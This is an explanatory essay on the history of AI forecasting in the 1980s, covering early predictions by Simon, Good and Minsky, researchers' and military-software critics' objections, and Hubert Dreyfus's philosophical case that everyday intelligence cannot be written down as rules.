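# Critiques of AI forecasting in the 1980s, and whether the difficulty of intelligence is evidence against near-term AI

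## What had been promised for AI by the 1980s, and what do the two sides disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people, such as proving a theorem or diagnosing a disease. By the 1980s it was about thirty years old. Several of its founders had predicted when machines would match or surpass the human mind, and some of those dates had already passed. A number of philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers now argued that the forecasts ignored how hard it is to formalise intelligence, which means stating it as explicit symbols and rules that a machine can follow without further judgement. The best-known replies came from Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist. They held that the difficulty shows only that nobody yet knows how to build an intelligent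 machine, and that engineers might succeed without a theory of intelligence. Later readers class both as early transhumanists, people who hold that technology can and should take humans beyond their present limits.

The dispute is about human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The programs of the time did far less.

### Rules and training

In symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the late 1980s, programs represent knowledge as symbols and reason over them with explicit rules. Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, explained the idea behind it in a mid-1980s lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*. He said that a system can think if and only if it can read, write, store and compare symbols and act on the result of the comparison. One rule he gave as an example was "If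 you see an open file, put a rook on it," where an open file is a column of the chessboard with no pawns on it. Simon estimated that a grandmaster knows at least 50,000 such patterns, each with advice attached. A program needs rules of thumb because it cannot try everything. There are about 10^120 possible games of chess, and in most interesting problems the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion. The Logic Theorist, a program that Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in the mid-1950s, searched selectively for proofs in mathematical logic. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, from Swarthmore College, reports that it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

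The commercial AI of the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies the rules of human specialists to one narrow field. Simon described two medical examples, MYCIN and CADUCEUS, which stored diseases with the symptoms that indicate them. Given a patient's first symptoms, such a program selected the candidate diseases and requested tests that would distinguish them. As results came in, it gave more weight to one diagnosis.

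A neural network is a program of many simple connected units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections, so nobody has to write them by hand. The British mathematician I. J. Good discussed an early case, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's "perceptron", in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). An image turns each point in a sensory grid on or off. Each association unit is randomly connected to some points that excite it and others that inhibit it. If x exciting points and y inhibiting points are on, the unit's output is (x − y)v, where v is a value that training can raise. To teach the machine to tell squares from circles, the experimenter shows it a square and reinforces the active units that feed the "square" response, then does the same with circles and the "circle" response. A new square will cover nearly the same area as some earlier square, so it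 will tend to produce the same response, even though nobody has defined a square for the machine. Good had heard only a rumour that the perceptron could do this, and complained that nobody had properly reported the experiments.

Research on such networks then nearly stopped. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites the standard textbook account that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple networks had severe limits, and that funding dwindled to almost nothing. Critics who wrote about "AI" in the early 1980s usually meant symbolic AI.

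### The forecasts of 1957 to 1970

The most famous forecasts come from a 1957 talk that Simon wrote with Newell and delivered himself. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. He added that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as people had applied their minds to. Simon gave no date for this last forecast, the only one about anything like human-level AI.

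The talk drew immediate criticism from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote to the journal that had printed it. Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958) summarized his complaint as being that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years late, but Simon never recanted. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for a citation the following year, in the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons.

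In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Critics have quoted the line ever since, usually without its context. Muehlhauser restored the surrounding passage, which describes a division of labour based on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does best to take the work at which it is relatively most productive. Simon expected machines to be relatively poor at flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving that no one had turned into a program, and face-to-face service work, so people would keep those jobs. Muehlhauser concludes that it is not clear Simon meant human-level AI. That may go a little far, because comparative advantage holds even where one party is better at everything, and Simon himself distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what people would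 do "economically". The context does not change his technical forecast, which had failed by 1980.

Good's forecasts were more explicit, and he kept revising them. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. The guess was conditional on success within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Such a machine could design a better one, he wrote, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he named 1978 and a cost of roughly 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten, but granted that his expectations might be wrong. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) predicts only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that would far outdo even the cleverest person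 at every kind of intellectual work, would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser reports that in 1970 Good's date was 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had named in 1962.

Unlike Simon, Good expected the first such machine to contain a large artificial neural network. He had already remarked in 1959 that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and the transhumanists of the 1980s relied on much the same idea.

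Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Muehlhauser traced both statements to their sources, and neither is disputed.

The quotation most often attributed to Minsky comes from Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It reported Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Minsky denied having said this. According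 to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". The rebuttal has not turned up, so the denial rests partly on Minsky's word. But the article is unreliable. It misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". It also describes the robot hurrying from office to office, but Bert Raphael, one of the researchers in charge, said that his team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. A forecast known only from this article should not count against Minsky, who had made a bold enough one in print anyway.

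These men did not speak for everyone, either. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser found that most early papers in the field gave no view on the timing.

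### The boom of the early 1980s

Optimism returned with expert systems. The first commercial success was R1, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the components needed for each machine a customer ordered. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated 40 million dollars a year. The chemical firm DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the whole industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

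In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and Britain restored AI funding that it had cut in the 1970s. In 1983 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme, which aimed to produce three military products: a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles.

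Muehlhauser thinks that this money was mostly not aimed at human-level AI, though he calls the evidence mixed. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it was about the trouble researchers had with even simple programs. A second *Fortune* article, in 1984, called expert systems a craze and said they had no more claim to intelligence than many ordinary programs. Daniel Crevier, who later wrote a history of the field, remembered thinking at the time that broad AI might be many years away but that narrow systems would arrive soon. Senior researchers also warned against inflated expectations, notably at a 1984 conference panel. One collection of published predictions contains only three from 1971 to 1992 about human-level AI or something close to it. Two were Moravec's and the third came from the AI researcher David Waltz.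 All three used hardware extrapolation, projecting when computers would match an estimate of the brain's computing power, and owed little to expert systems.

That collection is patchy, as Muehlhauser says himself, and a national plan for "intelligent computers" was ambitious. Still, if he is broadly right, the critics of the 1980s had two separate targets: dated forecasts of human-level AI, most of them from before 1971, and current promises about narrow products. If an expert system wasn't worth its cost, that would be evidence against the promises, but much weaker evidence about when human-level AI might arrive.

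By then, Simon no longer claimed that human-level AI was near, though he still claimed it was possible. In the mid-1980s lecture, he saw "no limits to the range of human thinking capabilities" that AI could cover, but he expected its boundaries to grow "gradually, not suddenly", and he gave no dates.

### Four different claims

Much of the argument about AI in this period runs together claims that a person could accept or reject separately:

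- Human-level AI is impossible. If this is true it settles the question of dates, because the answer is never. It needs an argument that covers every kind of machine, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.
- Symbolic methods cannot reach it. This is a claim about a technique. In 1961 Shannon suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any then in existence, yet he accepted that a computer could in principle imitate the brain if someone could describe the brain exactly. The claim yields a late date only if no other method is close to working.
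- It is very hard. This describes the size of the task or the depth of the ideas that it needs. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that AI required conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and guessed that they would take from five to 500 years. He was sure of the difficulty and had almost no opinion about the date.
- It is not near. Of the four, only this one is directly a claim about time.

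Writers easily moved from one to another. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most persistent of the critics, often wrote that some feat was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser notes that it is clear from context that Dreyfus meant a computer running symbolic programs.

John Searle made the decade's best-known philosophical argument in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's. The person still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His argument includes none of the four claims above. Searle assumed from the start that the machine could answer this well, so someone could accept his conclusion and still expect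 computers to do all human intellectual work within ten years.

Drexler and Moravec did not dispute that intelligence is hard, or that nobody in the 1980s could write it down as rules, but they disagreed with the critics about what this implies for when AI will arrive. The critics' evidence favours a distant date only if it is likely either that AI cannot be built until people can formalise intelligence, or that a problem still unsolved after thirty years of work will stay unsolved for a long time.

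## What did AI researchers in the 1980s say was wrong with the forecasts?

Some of the bluntest criticism of AI's promises came from people in the field. In 1984, at the height of the rush to buy expert systems, the main American AI conference held a panel in Austin on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of that panel.

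### The panel in Austin

Drew McDermott, a Yale researcher who chaired the session, opened by describing a worst case for the next five years. The driverless vehicles of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme would "fail to roll". The Fifth Generation project would fail, and the Japanese government would get out of computing. Every start-up would fail, and large companies such as Texas Instruments would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people already called this scenario the "AI Winter". McDermott thought neither it nor a milder version was very likely, but he had noticed a "deep unease" among researchers who had worked in AI for more than about four years.

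Roger Schank, also of Yale, wrote programs that read news stories. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much. Schank had replied that the problems were fun and he thought he could solve them in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that he might not manage it in fifty.

Researchers rarely report their own missed dates in public, so the admission carries some weight. But the fifty years referred to Schank's own research goals, not to human-level AI. He said the problems looked harder the more he learned about them, and that fewer people were working on them because companies were hiring researchers away to build products. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers. A change in incentives can quickly end a shortage of people, but it may not do the same for a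 shortage of ideas.

Schank expected any collapse to begin in big companies, which were setting up AI groups whose members had often read one book on the subject. When those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1 for Digital Equipment Corporation, doubted this. When he discussed particular systems with customers, he was often the one proposing something more ambitious. He thought people who got a useful program that fell short of their hopes would learn from it and keep paying for research. An audience member then asked for successful expert systems other than R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". McDermott named several, but he could not say how much anyone used them, apart from those at Digital.

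Ron Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, expected many failures and a shake-out among the expert-system companies, but enough successes to keep the funding coming. He did not think AI was unusual. In an earlier job he had looked at practically every computing project at the Naval Electronic Systems Command, and "every one of them had trouble", yet the government went on buying such systems. When a questioner recalled that DARPA had funded research on continuous speech from 1970 to 1975 and then cut it back severely, Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at "nil".

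B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought useful products would be about 10% AI and 90% other work. He expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble, rather than an AI winter. His view of faster machines is harder to determine because the printed transcript of his remarks reads as garbled in places. In it, he says that faster machines "could do the trick", but the surrounding passage seems to attack that belief.

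### Expert systems and the first-step fallacy

In *The Current State Of AI* (1983), Schank compared people who built an expert system for each new subject to linguistics students who earned doctorates by applying the latest theory of grammar to yet another language. He wanted programs that learned. A program that understands stories, he wrote, loses all credibility when it reads the same story three times without getting bored or even noticing. He therefore proposed defining AI as the science of programs that improve themselves through experience, and acknowledged that this would disqualify most people in the field. He also warned that sponsors would soon tell AI researchers to "put up or shut up".

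In a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Schank and Minsky said that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. If they were right, the boom was evidence that computing had become cheaper, but little evidence of progress towards intelligence.

Other critics objected to how people extrapolated from early results. In 1982, *Fortune* described the "first-step fallacy" as the assumption that a simple program that works is the first step toward a useful, intelligent one. Researchers who tried to take the next step had usually run into the combinatorial explosion. Hubert Dreyfus, in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the term to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and compares the mistake to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky.

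Schank's own programs are a good test because his group tried to take the next steps and he recorded the results in *Where's the AI?* (1991). His students built SAM in 1976. It could summarize, translate and answer questions about newspaper stories, but it was slow and handled only a few stories on a few subjects. FRUMP, which followed in 1978, was much faster, mainly because it drew fewer inferences and extracted only the gist. It covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on about 75% of the stories within them.

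A branch of the Defense Department had paid for FRUMP and wanted to use it. Schank hired people to enter more knowledge by hand, but after a year the program was only slightly more robust. His company then built ATRANS, which read messages about international money transfers between banks. ATRANS worked, and banks were still using it in 1991. At a Defense Department meeting about three years earlier, it was counted as one of only three AI programs in defence use. Building ATRANS took about thirty person-years, on top of the work on SAM and FRUMP, and much of the labour went into details such as the abbreviations of bank names.

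The finished product therefore covered far less than the demonstration, even though coverage had grown from a few subjects with SAM to fifty with FRUMP in two years. Schank's explanation was that a program's size grows faster than the number of cases it handles, so a program that works on fifty examples is more than ten times as large as one that works on five. He made a related point about SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1972 program for understanding English, which by his count worked on 31 examples. A programmer could match 31 sentences to 31 responses in a day. SHRDLU impressed people because they believed its method would extend to other sentences, but Schank thought it would not.

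This is one group's experience, and FRUMP and ATRANS both depended on people typing in knowledge. Schank's article also gives a counterexample. In 1974 a junior colleague at Yale had a program that recognized the spoken numbers from one to ten by comparing each sound with a stored prototype. Schank decided that this was not AI, because nobody could extend it to hundreds of thousands of words. By 1991 he admitted that one could now conceive of a program that used the same method for every word in English. Even an expert, then, could misjudge which small successes would grow. The fallacy is a good reason not to infer from an early success that the remaining work will be quick, but it gives no reason to think that the work will take a long time.

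### Common sense and logic

By 1987, Drew McDermott had moved from worrying about expectations to attacking a method. His paper *A Critique of Pure Reason* criticized the "logicists", who hoped to write down everyday knowledge in formal logic and have machines deduce conclusions from it. In a review, Reichgelt (1987) listed John McCarthy, Patrick Hayes and McDermott himself among those who had held this position. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott in rejecting the view that most reasoning is deductive. For example, a driver whose car won't start may reasonably guess that the battery is at fault without being able to prove it, and may later replace that guess with a better one.

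McCarthy's draft reply to McDermott, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), calls some of McDermott's difficulties real and others imaginary. It is optimistic about logic, but says that solving all the problems "might take a long time". The difficulties it lists include the frame problem (how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything in the world) and the qualification problem (how to allow for the endless circumstances that could stop an action from working). In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy also wrote that Hayes's attempt to formalise everyday physics was on the wrong track, but that it was not obvious how to set up a general framework for the subject. He therefore agreed with McDermott that nobody had yet formalised common sense, but he wanted to keep trying with logic, an approach McDermott was abandoning.

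In September 1984, McCarthy wrote in his answers to an *AI questionnaire from Bobrow and Hayes* (1984) that "all the major problems of AI seem untractable." He saw no limits to what AI could do, but could not predict where progress would come because the field needed new concepts. He wrote that AI would "absolutely revolutionize human society sometime in the next 5 to 500 years", the same range he had given in 1977, before the expert-system boom began. He was more definite about processing power, and saw no problems that would become easy just because there was more of it, which contradicted forecasts that dated AI by extrapolating hardware progress.

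Minsky (1982) gave a reason for this kind of agnosticism in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. He responded to people who find it absurd that a machine might compose a great symphony by saying that nobody yet understood how ordinary people write ordinary symphonies, and that until somebody did, there was no way to guess how difficult the great ones would be. He was arguing against people who thought machines could never do it, but his argument also counts against anyone confident that it will be easy.

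### The military programmes

The most detailed criticism concerned weapons, where the government had published plans that critics could check line by line. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, assessed the Strategic Computing plan in an article reprinted in Computers and People (1985). The plan's proposed budget was 600 million dollars over five years. It promised machines that could adapt to "unanticipated enemy behavior in the field" and envisaged almost complete reliance on automated systems for defence against nuclear missiles.

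The researchers objected that responding to the unexpected takes common sense. Someone who gives a friend directions to a house does not mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend will cope with them. Anything a person has learned in a lifetime may matter, and nobody can list in advance what will be relevant. The expert systems of the time, they wrote, had less common sense than a small child. The American missile warning system had already raised false alarms over a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape that an operator had loaded on the wrong drive. Each time, people had enough time to realize that something was wrong.

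The three blamed AI's repeated failure to keep its promises on naivety, unwarranted optimism and the habit of exaggerating in grant proposals. Patrick Winston of MIT had admitted to *Fortune* in 1982 that scarce funding had left researchers "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Ornstein and his co-authors also argued that when researchers fail to give a machine "understanding", they tend to redefine the word to fit what the machine does, while outsiders go on hearing the old meaning. At the Austin panel, Ohlander had said that there were not many "wild-eyed people" in government and had credited Strategic Computing to the enthusiasm of DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. A few months earlier, according to a newspaper report quoted in the article, a senator had asked Cooper what would happen if the president made a mistake during a missile attack, and Cooper had answered, "We might have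 the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft, resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight essays he sent with his resignation. Most of his case concerns the reliability of large programs rather than AI. He argued that such programs become reliable only through testing and correction in use. The shield's software would have to track targets whose behaviour nobody could know before the battle, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions or repair it during the short war it was meant for. He concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust it, and he did not expect another twenty years of research to change that.

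In an essay on whether AI could help, Parnas separated two meanings of the term. "AI-1" is the use of computers on problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. "AI-2" is a technique in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb and encode them. He had seen outstanding AI-1 work, and the best of it used ordinary mathematics and engineering fitted to the problem. He thought AI-2 was dangerous. The rules that people give are "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate", so programmers keep adding rules for cases the old ones miss, until nobody can predict what the program will do. Whenever he had looked closely at such a program, he had found that it handled a few obvious cases but failed in general. Its author had left the other cases to future researchers, and the improved version often never appeared.

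Parnas, an outsider to AI, was describing the same first-step fallacy. But he was judging whether a nation could stake its survival on a program working the first time. Human-level AI would have to meet a much lower standard, since people make mistakes too. Software projects outside AI also ran late. In 1977 Parnas began rebuilding a Navy program using the best available methods. The project was supposed to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985.

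McCarthy disputed the conclusion about missile defence. In his 1985 draft *Computing for SDI*, he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That answers a claim that verification is impossible in principle, but Parnas mainly complained that, in practice, nobody had a trustworthy specification to verify the program against. Some people in the defence industry were far more confident than either man. Harvey Fiala, an engineer at Rockwell International, argued that AI was advanced enough to supply 32% of the software for space and missile defence.

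### What became of the worst case

Drew McDermott's five years ended in 1989. By the early 1990s much of what he had described had happened in a weaker form.

- **Autonomous vehicles.** DARPA's experimental vehicle did roll, and it followed roads at a test site in Colorado. The agency ended the project in the late 1980s without a vehicle that an army could use.
- **The Fifth Generation.** The project ran until 1992 and built working parallel computers, but they found few commercial users and fell far short of the intelligent machines that the publicity had led people to expect. Japan's government did not leave computing, and soon began another research programme.
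- **Start-ups.** In 1988 Digital alone had 40 expert systems in use and more on the way, according to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. The companies that sold special computers for AI programming fared worst, because ordinary workstations caught up with their machines. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and its larger rival Symbolics in 1993. Many other AI firms shrank or closed, but not all of them.
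- **Funding.** DARPA cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s, despite Ohlander's assurance, but did not end it.
- **New names.** This had begun before the downturn did. At the panel itself, a man from a large company said that his group was trying to drop the term "AI" and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems".

A milder version of the winter McDermott had warned about did arrive, although he had thought even that unlikely. The downturn is weak evidence about how far away human-level AI was, because customers and governments stopped paying for narrow products that cost more to build and maintain than they had expected. They might have done so whether human-level AI was ten years away or two hundred.

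### What the critics did not claim

Hardly any of these people thought that intelligent machines were impossible. McCarthy saw no limits, and Minsky wrote his 1982 article to argue against the belief that computers could never think. Schank's 1983 article lists creativity among the field's current issues because he thought creative programs were the most likely way for computers to surpass people. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman said they did not question AI's power as a technology. Parnas came closest to dismissing AI in general. He wrote that artificial intelligence is to intelligence what artificial flowers are to flowers, alike from a distance but quite different close up. He meant that studying one would teach little about the other, and he set no limit on what computers might eventually do.

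AI researchers objected to the schedules, and most also objected to the methods. Much of the trouble they described came from writing knowledge down by hand. In Austin, Schank said that researchers would have to put tremendous amounts of knowledge into their programs "or else get them to learn them on their own". He expected a huge amount of engineering either way.

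## Why did Dreyfus and others hold that intelligence cannot be written down as rules?

AI researchers of the 1980s complained that writing knowledge down by hand was slow and that the resulting programs broke easily. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought nobody could ever finish writing it down. According to *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985), a profile in Science 85, he was teaching at MIT in the early 1960s when some of Minsky's students told him AI was about to solve the problems of perception and understanding that he taught. If they were right, then Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher Dreyfus followed, was wrong to hold that people make sense of things mainly by using them and living among them, and that theory comes later.

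Dreyfus argued the point for decades, later with his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician. Their argument has four steps:

1. Symbolic AI assumes that every domain has a theory, meaning a set of basic elements and a set of rules that relate them.
2. Everyday understanding consists mostly of know-how, and not of facts that someone could list.
3. People need some understanding of a situation before they can apply any rule to it.
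4. A programmer who puts that understanding into further rules will need still more rules for applying those, so the work never ends.

### Horse races, plans and context

Dreyfus set out the first claim, that rules always need something more, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Simon had done their early work. He thought AI researchers kept committing what he would later call the first-step fallacy, which is to treat an early success as a first step toward the full goal. He judged machine translation the field's clearest failure. Engineers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five American government agencies then spent about 16 million dollars on translation over ten years. He blamed the mistake on the belief that all intelligent activity lies on a single scale, so that harder tasks would need only more of what had worked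 on easier ones.

One of Dreyfus's examples is a bet on a horse race. A program could compare the horses' ages, jockeys and past results, and he granted that it might outdo an average handicapper on those facts alone. But something else may decide the race, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a fight between the jockey and the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the decisive one. Picking extra facts at random wouldn't help, because someone would first have to list the facts to pick from. Dreyfus thought people keep all these possibilities at the edge of awareness without examining them one by one.

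Seymour Papert, who ran MIT's AI laboratory with Minsky, replied in a scathing draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that people betting on a race also overlook the fact that decides it, and he accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human fallacy" of measuring machines against an intelligence that nobody has. This is a good reply, because bettors can't take account of everything any more than programs can.

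A different problem arises when nobody has defined the task exactly. A program must then work out which facts and operations matter. Newell and Simon's group used a planning program for this, but the planner must also distinguish what matters, so it needs a planner of its own, and so on without end unless a programmer makes the distinction. Dreyfus believed that people avoid this regress because they begin with a vague feeling that something is wrong, and often discover what they wanted only when some action relieves that feeling.

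The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this regress in his review of Dreyfus's 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* for The New York Review of Books. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, Dreyfus held that the chain of rules stops at plain facts about human life, namely that people just go on in certain ways and notice certain things. Williams agreed that such facts exist but saw no reason they could not be explained. If scientists could explain them, engineers might build a rough version of them into a machine. An ordinary computer already stops one such chain, because its circuits carry out the lowest-level instructions without a further rule for how to do so. The regress shows that rules must end in something other than a rule, but it does not show that only human beings can have it.

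Language raised a further difficulty, because a word's meaning depends on its context, and that context consists of other words whose meanings depend on it. A program that had to interpret all the other words before it could interpret any one of them could not start. In a 1986 article excerpted by *Technology Review* in *communication breakdown*, the Dreyfus brothers borrowed an example from speech research: "It isn't easy to wreck a nice beach" sounds much like "It isn't easy to recognize speech."

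Papert answered the charge of circularity with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone determines x or y, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. He also described a program by Adolfo Guzman that analysed line drawings of piled-up objects. Where one edge meets another in a T, the junction alone doesn't reveal which surface is in front. Guzman's program combined many such ambiguous clues to work out which surfaces belonged to which object. These examples show that mutual dependence is no barrier in principle, but they don't show that programmers could write down enough clues for a program to follow an ordinary conversation. Papert admitted that ambiguity in speech and written language was a serious practical problem.

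Papert also separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that there is a limit to what programs can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit was close. The arguments about horse races and context support at most the first claim. Dreyfus wrote that the limit existed "near or far off", and inferred from the slow progress of the previous few years that it was near. That progress had been made on tiny computers, and Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

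Dreyfus thought digital computers were suited to checkers but could play chess only to a limited extent. Papert thought the games differed mainly in the number of legal moves, roughly seven in an average checkers position and thirty in chess. Looking six moves ahead therefore means considering about 118,000 sequences of moves in checkers and 729 million in chess, a gap that faster hardware can close. By the time Papert wrote, a chess program at MIT had beaten Dreyfus.

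### Is there a theory of everyday life?

By the 1980s the Dreyfus brothers focused more on the assumption that every domain has a theory. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Daedalus, special issue *Artificial Intelligence*, 1988), they traced it back through Leibniz to Plato. Leibniz knew that craftsmen had never written down most of their skills, but he thought that someone could, because practice was "just another theory more complex and particular". Newell and Simon turned this outlook into the testable hypothesis that a physical system for manipulating symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

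The assumption works in physics because the same laws hold throughout, so physicists can study simple systems in isolation and combine the results. Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw no reason to expect this of everyday life. In Heidegger's example, a carpenter uses a hammer skilfully, in a setting of other tools, purposes and people's roles, without needing to have any of this in mind as a set of facts. Similarly, a child who plays with water for years learns how it typically behaves and how to respond, perhaps without ever acquiring a theory of liquids. If so, researchers failed to formalise everyday physics because there was no such theory to formalise.

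The brothers offered this as a possibility, and their main evidence was that everyone who had tried had failed. Leibniz could have replied that they failed only because the theory was very long. AI researchers seldom addressed Dreyfus's objection. In a history of the field that the brothers quote, Newell wrote that the published answers to Dreyfus had "simply not engaged this issue". In his memo, for example, Papert takes apart Dreyfus's claims about programs one by one, but dismisses Heidegger's reflections as irrelevant to whether an engineer can build a robot that plays ping-pong.

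### SHRDLU and the everyday world

Around 1970, many researchers hoped to build programs with everyday understanding by starting with "microworlds", small artificial domains that they could describe completely in a program. Winograd's SHRDLU worked in one that contained only blocks, pyramids and a few other simple objects on a screen. A user typed commands and questions in English, and the program moved the objects and answered. Researchers planned to make such domains gradually more realistic and join them together.

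Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought this plan confused a "universe" with a "world". A universe is a set of related facts, and a scientist can study one part of it and add the rest later. A world, such as business or the theatre, is a body of purposes, skills and practices that makes sense only to people who share ordinary human concerns. Nobody could understand business before knowing about promises, money and greed. Business and theatre grow out of everyday life, so a programmer can't build a model of everyday life by combining them.

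In SHRDLU's best-known demonstration, a user told the program which blocks they owned and then asked whether any of those blocks were in the box. SHRDLU answered correctly. But in the program, "own" meant only that a block fitted the description the user had typed. The word had no connection with buying, lending, giving or stealing, and adding more blocks would not have created one.

Winograd came to agree with the critics. According to the Dreyfus brothers, he "lost faith" in AI and taught Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. In 1986 he published *Understanding Computers and Cognition* with Fernando Flores, a former finance minister of Chile. One of the book's examples shows that what counts as water depends on why someone is asking. A person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first looks, finds none, and learns that the water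 is in the cells of an eggplant. The answer is true by the chemical definition of water but useless to someone who is thirsty. A programmer could redefine water as something to drink, but then the program would mislead a person who asks because damp would spoil what they want to store there.

Winograd and Flores concluded that nobody can program a computer to be intelligent, and that designers should instead build tools that help people work and communicate. Their example supports only the narrower conclusion that no fixed definition of "water" suits every purpose. A machine that could work out the speaker's purpose would give the right answer without a fixed definition.

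### Jack's second kite

The Dreyfus brothers used the term "commonsense knowledge problem" for the general difficulty of giving a machine the everyday understanding that people use without stating it. *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998), notes of a lecture by Hubert Dreyfus, describes an example from Eugene Charniak, who wanted a program to answer questions about children's stories as well as a four-year-old. Penny and Janet go to a store to get presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides on a kite, but Penny tells her not to get it, because Jack has a kite and will make her "take it back".

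The story leaves out that the presents are for Jack and that the kite would be one of them. A programmer can supply these facts with a frame, Minsky's term for a data structure that describes a typical situation and fills in what is usually true unless something contradicts it. A birthday frame would record that guests bring presents for the person whose birthday it is and usually buy them in a store.

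The program cannot tell from the frame what "it" means. The last kite Penny mentioned is the one Jack already has, so a program following a simple rule of grammar would conclude that this kite goes back to the store. A four-year-old knows that Janet would return the new one. To get this right, the program needs something like a rule that people don't want two of the same thing.

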